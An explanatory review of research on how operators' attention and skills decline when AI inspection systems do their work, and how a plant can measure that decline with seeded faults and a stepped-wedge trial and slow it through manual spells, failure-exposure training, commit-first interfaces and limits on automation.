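Judging newcomers by work they did with AI may overrate their skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's logic-puzzle scores with AI overestimated how well they later did alone. Among people who had not used the AI, earlier scores underestimated later ones because these people were still improving. Similarly, a trainee on the moulding line who accepts every correct suggestion would have an excellent record but might be unable to diagnose a fault alone.

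At least one experiment has found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people identified the root cause of a problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Among people with less education, those who had used AI did modestly better on the questions, and among people with more education, they did no worse. This is encouraging because finding a root cause is much like an operator's work. But the questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so the results don't show whether they could diagnose a new one.

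The only evidence covering several years is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted tended to improve more slowly, except among those who had reached elite contests. Strong programmers may use AI in ways that help them learn, or people who use it that way may be more likely to reach those contests.

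### Skills that a plant can give up

Some losses of skill are harmless. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), responding to the colonoscopy study in a letter with the same title, distinguish between following wrong AI advice and "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of a task less and pay more attention to other parts. They compare skill reallocation to using calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

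By that standard, a plant could let operators forget how to calculate cooling times by hand if they can safely stop the line whenever the software fails. But it would still need someone who can tell a cold mould from a faulty sensor, because the line can't restart until someone has done that.

Not every operator needs to be able to diagnose serious faults. Suppose 20 operators each meet three a year. None gets enough practice, but a specialist who handled all 60 would diagnose more than one a week. Stops would be longer while the plant waited for the specialist, and it would need a second one to cover holidays. The operators would still have to notice that something was wrong.

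Experience also offers some protection against skill loss. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review of research on complex skills, reports that people with more experience, motivation and cognitive ability are more likely to retain what they learned. Pilots' hand-flying skills fit this pattern, but their trouble with navigation suggests that even thousands of hours of flying may not protect a mental skill that the machine has taken over completely.

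### What kind of practice, and how often

Simulated process plants are the closest laboratory equivalent to the operator's job. In two experiments with 68 people each, volunteers learned how to start up a simulated plant and later received different kinds of refresher. Practising the procedure again or demonstrating it helped them retain the skill, although demonstrating it took more mental effort. A knowledge test or symbolic rehearsal, in which people go through the steps in their heads, helped them retain knowledge of the procedure. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) extended the comparison of practice, testing and symbolic rehearsal to different types of task, in three studies of 80 people each.

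Refreshers can therefore be cheap, since an operator can take a short test or rehearse a start-up without stopping production. But these volunteers had only recently learned the task, so the experiments are better evidence about keeping a new skill than about restoring an old one. Remembering a start-up procedure is also easier than adaptive transfer, Frank and Kluge's (2017) term for solving a problem for the first time.

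There is less evidence from the field. According to *What should I do now?*, the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. The paper reports two studies by Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025). In the first, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality. In the second, 45 people practised teamwork skills on the job over three sessions, with assessments before and after. Both studies suggest that short refreshers are practical at work, but they are too small to show how long the benefit lasts or whether it helps in a real emergency.

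Practice needs to include unfamiliar faults. The pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the others when instruments failed, perhaps because training repeats a few well-known failures. A supervisor on the moulding line could take a different fault from the maintenance records each time and ask the operator to diagnose it before seeing the software's suggestion. Shen and Tamkin think programmers without AI scored better because they encountered and fixed errors themselves, which is a good reason to let operators struggle for a few minutes before they get help.

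Practising on the real controls probably also helps. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 0.94 when the later test matched the original training conditions and 2.07 when it didn't, though the second figure comes from only four results. Using the real machine also teaches the operator how it behaves now.

The evidence on frequency is good enough to rule out relying on annual training alone for an important manual procedure. On the illustrative curve, an operator who fully refreshes the skill every three months keeps at least 73% of the original gain, compared with 28% for one who does so once a year. As a rough comparison from aviation, Casner and colleagues report that the rules let pilots fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but allow a gap of only six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thought.

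No study has established how often factory operators need to practice diagnosing faults to keep the skill. Since mental skills tend to fade faster than physical ones, a sensible starting point is a full manual restart every three months and a short diagnosis exercise every month. At 20 minutes each, the monthly exercises would take each operator four hours a year. New operators need much more practice at first, including enough time running the machine by hand to make and correct their own mistakes.

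## How to measure the decline in a working factory

To catch a fault, an operator has to look at the right part or reading, recognise that something is wrong, and act correctly before it is too late. Complacency mainly affects the looking, while skill decay affects the recognising and the acting. One formula combines them:

catch rate = chance of looking × chance of recognising the fault × chance of acting correctly in time

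The chance of recognising a fault is based only on faults the operator looked at, and the chance of acting correctly only on faults the operator recognised. The numbers below are invented.

| | Looks | Recognises | Acts correctly in time | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| A year later | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

At launch the operator misses 19% of faults, which is fairly ordinary. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives typical error rates of 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks. A year later the operator misses 52%, although no single factor has fallen drastically. Restoring the looking factor to 0.95 would cut the misses to 35%, while restoring either of the other factors to its launch value would cut them only to about 46%. A plant with these numbers should therefore work on attention before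 it pays for training.

Inspection researchers have long split performance in a similar way, into searching and deciding. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, fitted such a model to 416 airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing a home-made bomb. They needed only the screeners' answers and response times. If people search at random, the share of targets they find within *t* seconds is roughly

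*P* × (1 − e^(−(*t* − *N*)/*S*))

Here *P* is the share they would find with unlimited time, *S* is the average search time, and *N* is the time they spend on anything other than searching. The model fitted well, with an average r² of about 0.8.

Suppose an operator has a *P* of 90%, an *S* of three seconds and an *N* of two seconds. At 11 seconds a part, they find 86% of faults. At five seconds a part, they find only 57%, even though they recognise the faults they see just as well. Some problems don't show up in response times, though, as the circuit-board experiment showed.

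### When the factors move together

The formula is exact if a plant follows the same faults through all three steps. It can be wrong if the plant measures looking from screen logs, recognising from a test and acting from a drill, then multiplies the averages. Suppose half the operators succeed 90% of the time at each step and the other half succeed 50% of the time. The average for each step is 70%, so the formula gives a catch rate of 34%, but the true rate is 43% because the same operators do well at every step.

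Multiplying the averages can also give a figure that is too high. This happens when some operators only glance at nearly everything, while others look at less but examine it properly.

Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, argues that human failures occur together because they share causes, rather than because one error leads to the next. On a moulding line, a shared cause such as a tired crew or a faster cycle could lower all three factors in the same week.

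Misses can also come in runs. Nuclear safety analysts allow for this with a method from 1983 called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). If an operator normally misses a fault with probability *k*, the chance of missing the next one after a miss is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

where *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With *k* at 0.2 and *a* at 0.5, the operator has a 60% chance of missing the next fault. The chance of missing three bad parts in a row is then 7.2%, compared with 0.8% if the misses were independent. That matters for a cracked mould, where the plant is counting on the operator to notice one of the next few bad parts.

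*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the values of *a* in THERP never had a documented basis. Its estimates of *a*, from students running a simulated nuclear plant, ranged from about 0.2 to 1. Each estimate rested on only one or two cases in which a student failed at both actions, so a factory would do better to measure *a* for itself.

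### Why waiting for natural faults fails

A plant could simply wait for faults to occur and count how many its operators catch. Craig's 1984 review put critical signals in some inspection jobs at about one every two weeks. To compare two catch rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the plant needs this many faults in each period, by the standard formula that Select Statistics gives:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

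The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the circuit-board experiment, students working alone caught about 84% of the robot's misses, and students who checked after the robot caught 66%. Telling those rates apart requires 87 faults per period. At one fault every two weeks, collecting 87 faults at one station takes more than three years, and a before-and-after comparison needs two such periods.

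Detecting even the fall from 81% to 48% requires about 28 faults per period. The operator would take 56 weeks to encounter that many, which is longer than the decline itself took. Detecting a modest fall is impractical. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 295 faults per period for distinguishing 80% from 70%, which would take over 11 years.

Differences between workers make things worse. Ann Speed, one of the contributors to See and colleagues, ran experiments with more than 1,000 airport screeners. She reports that differences between people often far outweighed anything the researchers changed, and that no test they tried explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. Thirteen results from one operator therefore carry less information than one result from each of 13 operators. The usual correction is to divide the number of results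 by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of results per person and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, measures how alike one person's results are. (The same correction applies to people in groups. *The instructional modality used for contextual vertical integration of anatomy* used it for tutorial groups of 12 with an ICC of 0.05, which made 396 students worth about 255.) It matters most when a plant compares different people. If it compares the same people at two dates, the differences that stay constant cancel out.

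Seeded faults avoid the long wait. A seeded fault is a known error that someone places in the work to test whether the overseer finds it. If ten operators each receive one a week, they will produce 87 results in about nine weeks.

Seeded faults have to be rare, because people catch a larger share of faults when faults are common. An operator who spends five seconds on each part inspects about 25,000 parts in a working week, so one seeded fault a week hardly changes how common faults are. Seeding ten a day would give results much sooner, but it would also make the catch rate look better than it is.

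### A trial on ten lines

Suppose a plant has ten similar inspection lines with six operators each, and plans to introduce an AI inspection system. It could run a two-year trial like this:

1. Seed faults on all ten lines for three months before any AI arrives, to get a baseline.
2. Divide the lines at random into five groups of two. Introduce the AI to one group every three months until four groups have it. The fifth group works without AI until the trial ends.
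3. Give each operator about one seeded fault a week, at unpredictable times and at three levels of difficulty. On lines with AI, the system must show every seeded part as good, so that only the operator can catch it.
4. Every three months, test operators with the AI switched off, on parts with known answers.
5. Log how long operators spend on each part, what they open on the screen, when they overrule the AI and what they do next.

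Researchers call this kind of random-order rollout a stepped-wedge design. It suits organisations that can't introduce something everywhere at once, as Brown and Lilford (2006) explain in *The stepped wedge trial design*. *Effect of an Intersectoral Telemedicine Intervention on Hospitalization in Nursing Home Patients* reports a trial of about this size, in which 24 nursing homes switched to telemedicine in four randomised steps, three months apart, over two years. In a pure stepped-wedge trial, every group gets the intervention before the end. Here the fifth group goes without AI throughout the trial, which is worth the delay because after month 12 no other line could show how catch rates would have changed without AI.

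The table gives the months that each group has worked with AI.

| Group | End of month 6 | End of month 12 | End of month 18 | End of month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| C | No AI | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| D | No AI | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| E | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI |

A hot summer or a difficult new product should affect every group in the same calendar month. Complacency should instead depend on how many months a group has worked with AI, so the plant can tell the two apart.

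Researchers have usually analysed stepped-wedge trials as if a treatment worked at once and its effect then stayed constant, according to Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*. That assumption would be unsuitable here, because the trial is meant to test whether the effect changes. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) warns that this assumption can even make a harmful effect look helpful, or the reverse. The plant should estimate a separate effect for each quarter since the AI arrived.

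A group of two lines has 12 operators, who receive 156 seeded faults between them in 13 weeks. With an ICC of 0.05, these provide as much information as about 98 independent results, just above the 87 needed. Reaching the same precision for each level of difficulty separately would take about nine months. If the operators differ as much as airport screeners seem to, comparisons between groups would take even longer.

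### What each measurement can tell a plant

A plant needs to test its seeded faults before using them to measure a decline, because faults that everyone or nobody finds can't reveal one. *Determining the efficacy of visual inspections at detecting non-biosecurity-compliant goods* (2024) shows how to grade faults by difficulty. In that experiment, 11 inspectors searched batches of model mandarins for square marks in six sizes and six shades of brown. They found more of the large, dark marks and missed most of the small, faint ones.

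Grading also helps to show whether operators miss defects because they don't look carefully or because they don't recognise them. An operator who overlooks a missing corner almost certainly did not look at the part properly. An operator who finds every missing corner but has begun to overlook faint colour changes may be losing the ability to recognise them, or may be looking too briefly. The log of review times can help to distinguish between the two.

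The tests without AI separate inattention from lost skill. If an operator's catch rate falls during normal work but their test score holds steady, they can still find faults but are paying less attention. If both fall, they probably need practice. The tests should take place at the operator's own station, with the usual noise and interruptions. Speed's team put its simulator at real airport checkpoints to include these conditions, and because managers who had once been screeners were quick to dismiss unrealistic tests.

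Each test also gives operators practice, which could slow the decline it is supposed to measure. A plant can limit this by testing a different third of its operators each quarter.

Some products have defects so rarely that asking a person to find them makes little sense. Colin Drury, writing in See and colleagues, says that inspection becomes ineffective at about one defect in a million, and that factories look for early signs of trouble instead. A plant that does this could seed a drifting temperature reading rather than a bad part.

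### Worse oversight or better AI?

The override rate is the share of the AI's results that operators overrule. Plants can get it from their logs for nothing, so it is a tempting measure of oversight. But it falls when operators become less careful, and it also falls when the AI makes fewer mistakes. If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, operators catch a share *C* of its errors, and they wrongly overrule a share *F* of its correct results, then

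override rate = *pC* + (1 − *p*)*F*

The table shows 10,000 results, with *F* at 1% throughout.

| | AI errors | Errors overruled | Correct results overruled | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 500 | 405 | 95 | 5.0% | 95 |
| Better AI, same oversight | 294 | 238 | 97 | 3.4% | 56 |
| Same AI, worse oversight | 500 | 240 | 95 | 3.4% | 260 |

A manager who sees the override rate fall from 5.0% to 3.4% can't tell whether the number of errors getting through has nearly halved or nearly tripled.

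Seeded faults resolve this because they measure *C* directly, however often the AI fails. To measure *p*, the plant can pick parts at random, regardless of what the AI and the operator decided about them, and check them with a gauge. In a sample of 2,000, it should find about 100 AI errors if the AI is unchanged and about 59 if it has improved, a difference that is usually large enough to detect. If the AI's software is updated during the trial, the plant can run each new version on stored images of the same parts to measure how much the AI has changed, without involving the operators.

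Both changes can also happen together, since people tend to miss more when there is less to find.

### How long anyone has watched

Few researchers have followed factory workers and their machines for more than a few weeks, and those who did mostly asked how the workers felt. Weiss and Huber (2016), in *User Experience of a Smart Factory Robot*, interviewed car assembly workers three weeks after a prototype robot arrived and found that its fixed sequence of steps made the workers less flexible. *Deploying Robots in a Production Environment* reports interviews with 10 semiconductor workers about what they expected of new robots, how they got used to them, and what the consequences were. For *Filtering Touch* (Barker and Jewitt, 2021), a researcher spent a week at a glass factory where a cobot oils one side of the moulds and an operator oils the other.

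At one semiconductor factory, operators came to rate a new unfenced robot arm more favourably over the first months, but the improvement seemed to fade after a year. Their ratings of older, fenced robots hardly changed. Only about 20 people answered each time, and how pleasant they find a robot to work with is weak evidence of how often anyone checks it.

The best evidence on how trust changes comes from simulated plants. In Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control three processes by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. A fault affected their trust gradually, over several later trials. A model based on trust and self-confidence that also allowed for individual habits explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers. People also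 monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it.

Later work has not fully settled how trust in machines grows. Muir and Moray concluded in 1996 that it rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. A more recent review, *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024), concludes that people tend to trust machines from the start and lose that trust quickly when they see an error. If so, an inspection AI whose failures mostly go unnoticed could keep its operators' trust for a very long time.

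Experiments with cobots have the same limits. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* tested 32 people with a simulated cobot. Most were recruited through a university, and none had worked with a robot arm before. *Assessing Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots using Structural Equation Modeling* (2023) calls for long-term experiments with workers and robots.

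| What people did | How long researchers followed them | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored gauges in a flight simulation | Four 30-minute sessions | Share of the software's misses caught |
| Checked circuit boards after a robot | About 90 minutes | Share of the robot's misses caught |
| Inspected Siemens products with AI | Up to 35 minutes | Accuracy, and AI errors overruled |
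| Read mammograms with added cancers | Nine months | Share of cancers found |
| Worked with a new robot arm | A year and a half | Ratings of the experience |

The studies that measured how many machine errors people caught lasted only minutes or hours, while the months-long studies measured other things. The fall from 0.81 to 0.48 over a year therefore illustrates what might happen, and nobody has shown that a real inspection line declines that far or that fast. The mammogram study is still a useful precedent because it shows that researchers can seed faults into skilled people's ordinary work for most of a year.

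### Spotted seeds, watched workers and new crews

Operators may learn to recognise the seeded faults. If one technician makes all the scratches with the same tool, or always slips the parts in after lunch, a rising catch rate could mean that operators have noticed the pattern. Real defects saved from production are better than artificial ones, and the plant should retire each part after a few uses. It can also check whether operators catch reused parts more often than fresh ones. Someone has to recover the seeded parts that operators miss, perhaps with a hidden tag that a scanner reads before packing. Where operators judge images on a screen, the plant can insert an image instead, so there is no part to recover.

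People also behave differently when they know that someone is watching. Discussing their own circuit-board experiment, Linda Onnasch and Dietlind Cymek's team said that social loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know they are under observation, according to Robohub. A factory trial has the same weakness. In Cymek's earlier work on pairs, loafing disappeared when people expected feedback on their individual performance, so scoring each operator could eliminate the loafing that the trial is meant to measure.

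The comparison lines only partly correct for the effect of being watched, because it may be small for operators who already inspect every part themselves and large for those who have begun to rely on an AI. A long baseline period gives everyone time to get used to the measurements. Customer complaints and returns, which the plant records anyway, provide a rough check on the results.

Staff turnover can also hide the decline. Suppose a line's catch rate has fallen to 48% after a year, and newcomers with a catch rate of 81% then replace a third of its operators. The line's average rises to 59%, although nobody has improved. The plant should therefore count months of exposure for each person as well as for each line. A factory can replace participants who leave, as the nursing-home trial did, but it should group newcomers who have never inspected without AI separately. Following only the operators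 who stay would still distort the results if bored operators leave first.

### When oversight data becomes surveillance

A record of how many seconds each person spent on each part, and how often they disagreed with the machine, is as useful for measuring oversight as it is to a manager who wants to speed up the line or choose whom to dismiss. Lucas and colleagues warn that workers tend to assume a new system will protect them from harm, and may not realise that it collects personal data.

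Workers may also have little real choice about joining a study. *The Social Triad Model* describes one at a manufacturing firm that planned to introduce cobots. The researchers recruited staff through the firm, and the staff were interested mainly because they worried about the robots' safety, having to retrain and losing their jobs. People with those worries are unlikely to see a test of their attention as neutral research.

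Fear would also make the data unreliable. An operator who thinks a low override rate looks bad can overrule a few correct results every shift, and one who thinks fast reviews look bad can leave each image open while doing something else. Both would look more careful in the logs without catching any more faults.

The plant should agree on the rules with its workers before it collects any data. It should tell them that seeded faults exist, but not when they will appear. An outside researcher can hold the key that links results to names, so that managers see figures only for whole production lines. A written agreement can bar the use of the data for pay or discipline. A manager who sees only averages can't offer extra practice to the one operator who needs it, but operators could receive their own scores privately and ask for training themselves. Where a missed fault could injure someone, the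 agreement should also set a score below which the researcher will tell the plant, and state that the response will be retraining.

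## Measures that slow the decline, and safeguards that need no attention

A plant that knows which part of its catch rate has fallen can choose a matching remedy. Some remedies make operators look more often, and others keep them able to recognise a fault or deal with it. All of them take time and have only partial effects, so plants also need safeguards that work when nobody is watching.

### Handing the task back for a while

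The most direct remedy is to give the task back to the person now and then. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during the work. Parasuraman and colleagues tried it in 1996 with the gauge-monitoring task described earlier. Halfway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, some people monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the software took over again.

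*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) gives an early account of this research. In the first 40 minutes, non-pilots caught about 35% of the malfunctions that the software missed. After a period of doing the task manually, they caught about 62%, significantly more than people whose software had stayed on throughout. Experienced pilots also improved, though they started from a higher level. The experiment with non-pilots had only 18 people in three groups, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

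Giving a manual spell only to those who had been monitoring poorly worked about as well as giving one to everyone. A plant that can identify its careful operators could therefore spare them the extra work. The benefit tended to fade, but in a further experiment a second manual spell half an hour after the first kept detection above its original level. Nobody has shown how often an operator would need such spells over a year.

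During manual spells, people working alone miss malfunctions that the software would have caught. If the software catches 87.5% of malfunctions, as the better version did in the 1993 experiment, and a person alone catches 75%, the person misses twice as many.

| Arrangement | Malfunctions caught |
|---|---|
| Software always on, person catches 35% of its misses | 91.9% |
| Software on, person catches 62% of its misses | 95.3% |
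| Person alone | 75% |
| One manual spell of ten minutes in every hour | 91.9% |

If the software is turned on once an hour, the loss while it is off cancels the gain while it is on. A plant could turn it on less often, or keep it running in the background and have it intervene only when the person misses something. The second option should work much better in theory, though a person who knows about the backup may not try as hard.

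Switching too often may also do harm. In one study in Morrison's collection, people switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control three to ten times in 20 minutes, and those who switched more did worse. They may have switched more because they were already struggling. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting drop in performance when people took a task back, so ten minutes is probably not too short.

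Researchers have also tried to time the switches between manual and automatic control better. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues estimated people's engagement from electrical signals on the scalp and switched a tracking task accordingly. Each person had a partner who received the same switches regardless of the partner's own brain activity. The two groups performed about equally well, although people prone to complacency had better situation awareness with the brain-based system.

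In a second experiment, participants chose when to turn on the automation by pressing a button. They managed resources worse than partners who had no control over when it switched on or off, and reported a higher workload. On this evidence, a factory has no reason to buy headsets. A fixed schedule is simpler and doesn't require operators to decide when to switch.

### Letting people see the machine fail

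In failure-exposure training, an instructor makes the system give a wrong answer during practice, and the trainee has to find the error.

The second life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of a single failure. The aid gave half of the 88 engineering students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end. Each cell in the table represents 22 students.

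| Earlier experience | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 6 | 3 |
| One failure | 0 | 2 |

Overall, 4.5% of students who had already seen one bad diagnosis followed the wrong advice, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. Nearly all of this large difference came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students in one group and two in the other followed the wrong advice, which is no evidence of a difference.

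Other measurements of how long the effect lasts are more encouraging. The early failure lowered students' trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they still opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure, and this gap lasted the whole two-hour session. It is unknown whether it would last six months.

This training takes little extra work, since an instructor can add a wrong diagnosis to an exercise that operators would do anyway. It works best if the error resembles those the real system makes. An operator who has seen the camera miss a large crack may learn to distrust it in general but still not know that it is unreliable on faint colour changes. General distrust also causes mistakes, as it did in the Siemens factory, where workers who saw only the AI's score overruled many of its correct judgements.

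### Seeded faults as a remedy

Seeded faults can improve inspectors' catch rate as well as measure it. They make faults less rare, so inspectors want less evidence before rejecting an item. They also give inspectors feedback and a reason to keep looking even when the machine hardly ever fails.

Airport baggage screening is the longest-running case. For more than two decades, airports have used threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the machine displays a message that the item was artificial. It also displays a message when the screener misses one.

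Nobody knows how many real weapons get past screeners, so it is hard to tell how much seeding helps to find them. Seeding doesn't guarantee good detection. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests covered whole checkpoints, including body searches, so they don't measure how well screeners read X-ray images.

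Seeds meant to change behaviour have to be common, unlike the rare ones used to measure it. An operator who spends five seconds on each part inspects 5,040 parts in a seven-hour shift. Raising the share of defective parts to about 1% requires 50 seeds a shift. If each takes ten seconds to deal with, they take up about eight minutes of the shift.

False alarms may be the larger drawback. If the camera catches 99% of defects, the operator is left with about one real defect every two shifts. If seeding moves the operator from the high response threshold in the earlier signal-detection example to the low one, the catch rate rises from 65% to 90%, or about one more real defect every eight shifts. But false alarms rise from 0.5% to 5% of good parts, or by about 226 parts a shift, so the operator rejects roughly 1,800 more good parts for each additional defect caught. That makes sense only if missing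 a defect is extremely expensive, or if someone can re-check the rejected parts quickly.

A short burst of practice may achieve some of the same effect without disturbing production. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that brief sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. An operator could start the shift with five minutes of images in which half the parts are bad. The plant should keep these practice images separate from the rare seeds it uses for measurement, because mixing them would make the results hard to interpret.

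### Breaks and rotation

A break can reverse much of the decline that sets in during a single watch. For this reason, European aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of reviewing X-ray images at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. If screeners did nothing else in those ten minutes, an airport would need three people for every two machines. But they can search bags or direct passengers during that time, so the airport needs fewer extra staff.

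Breaks probably do little to reduce complacency. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students had short breaks between 40-minute blocks but still opened fewer of the relevant readings with each block. They did continue to open most of the readings that were strictly necessary.

Rotation moves people between jobs during a shift. This gives them a rest from monitoring, and someone arriving from another station may notice a change that the previous operator had got used to. If one of the jobs involves running a machine by hand, rotation also maintains manual skill.

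The drawback of rotation is that an operator who rotates among four machines gets only a quarter as much experience with each, and may be less able to tell an odd but harmless vibration from a failing bearing. Rotating people between watching a machine and doing manual work on the same line is safer than moving them among unrelated lines. A short handover also helps, since someone who has just sat down will find it hard to recognise a slow drift.

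### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Operators can also record their judgement before they see the machine's result, so that they can't simply confirm it. This should reduce loafing, which did not appear in Cymek's experiments when second checkers couldn't see the first checker's decisions.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in 2021. People followed wrong AI advice less often when the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer, than when it showed the advice with an explanation. People also tended to like the most effective designs least, which matters if they have to use one all day.

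Committing to an answer first can create a different bias. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional judgement were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague. The procedure makes people rely less on the AI, but that improves decisions only if they are right often enough when they disagree with it.

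A plant therefore needs a way to settle disagreements that doesn't rely on the operator reconsidering. On a moulding line, this could be a gauge measurement or a colleague who hasn't seen either answer. The plant also needs to limit the time that unaided judgements add. If a full unaided judgement takes ten seconds longer than confirming the camera's result, asking for one on every part would add about 14 hours over 5,000 parts. Asking for one on every fiftieth part would add about 17 minutes and still provide a continuous record of how well the operator inspects alone.

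### How much the machine should do

Another approach is to give the machine less to do, whereas all of the measures above leave its role much as it is. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and others published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) sums up the result as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls", meaning that more automation helps more while it works but does more harm when it fails.

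For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people did with them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ). A value of +1 means that people did better with every increase in automation, and −1 means that they did worse with every increase.

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with degree of automation | Number of experiments |
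|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported. The other correlations are weaker, and the loss after a breakdown would narrowly miss the usual cut-off for significance in a two-sided test.

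The sharpest loss seemed to come when automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers suggest that choosing an action helps people remember and understand the state of the system. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern.

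That recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for the exact boundary is thin. Six experiments compared automation on both sides of it, but only two of them, both run by the same three researchers, measured performance by hand after a breakdown. In one of these, Manzey and colleagues' comparison of three aids for the life-support system, the loss appeared one step past that boundary. Students whose aid named the fault got better at stabilising the system by hand between the first and last blocks, as did those whose aid also listed the right actions. Only students whose aid carried out the actions for them got slightly worse.

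In the same experiment, students with the most automated aid took 20.9 seconds to identify a fault, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two groups. All three aids gave identical diagnoses, so this group was faster mainly because it spent less time verifying them. With the most complicated faults, they often skipped the test actions that would have confirmed the diagnosis. Some of the apparent benefit of more automation may therefore come from checking less, which is a problem when the diagnosis is wrong.

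In another experiment Wickens describes, people steered a simulated robot arm for spacecraft by hand, followed a guidance line on the screen, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After six runs without a failure, the system received wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. The autopilot had produced the best results on ordinary runs but produced the worst on this one. The guidance line provided part of the autopilot's benefit on ordinary runs, and its results on the failed run were only slightly worse than steering by hand.

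The choice between two degrees of automation depends on how often the machine fails. If the more automated version saves *G* dollars per hour of normal operation, but makes each failure *L* dollars more expensive because the operator responds less well, it pays off when failures are on average more than *L*/*G* hours apart. Suppose software that changes the mould temperature itself saves $20 an hour in scrap compared with software that only recommends the change, but adds $8,000 to the cost of each failure. The two versions break even at one failure every 400 hours. The case for more automation therefore gets stronger as the machine becomes more reliable, unless the extra harm from a failure is an injury.

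### Can transparency avoid the trade-off?

Wickens argues that transparent displays may offer a plant a "free lunch", helping people handle automation failures without reducing the benefits of automation. A transparent display shows people what the automation is doing and why, or clearly shows them the raw data it uses. This should help if people do badly after a failure because they have lost track of the situation.

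He supports the idea with research by Fitri Trapsilawati on 48 people with experience of air traffic control. A computer aid recommended how to keep aircraft apart, and it worked perfectly until one recommendation sent an aircraft towards another. Half the participants had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes. Those without it handled the aid's first failure much less successfully than ordinary traffic. The drop in performance was much smaller for those with the side view, who also handled ordinary traffic slightly better.

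The result is impressive, but besides explaining the aid, the side view showed people vertical information that the normal radar display presented poorly. It improved their situation awareness in every condition, and a controller with no aid might also have benefited from it. Wickens also points out that the research didn't test what happens when less automated support fails, and that "the full experiment remains to be done".

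Other tests have given mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that transparency helped people work with automation of individual components. The benefits did not reappear in the third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures. This is discouraging for factories, because people have the most trouble keeping track of automation that runs a procedure by itself.

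Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies found no conclusive evidence that transparency improves performance on average. A more recent study, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), found that greater transparency helped people use an aid more accurately, decide faster and feel less burdened. Giving people feedback on how well their trust matched the aid's reliability had no such benefit. Whether transparency helps seems to depend on what a display reveals and how much work it takes to read. A display that shows why the camera passed each part does not help an operator who is packing boxes and not looking at it.

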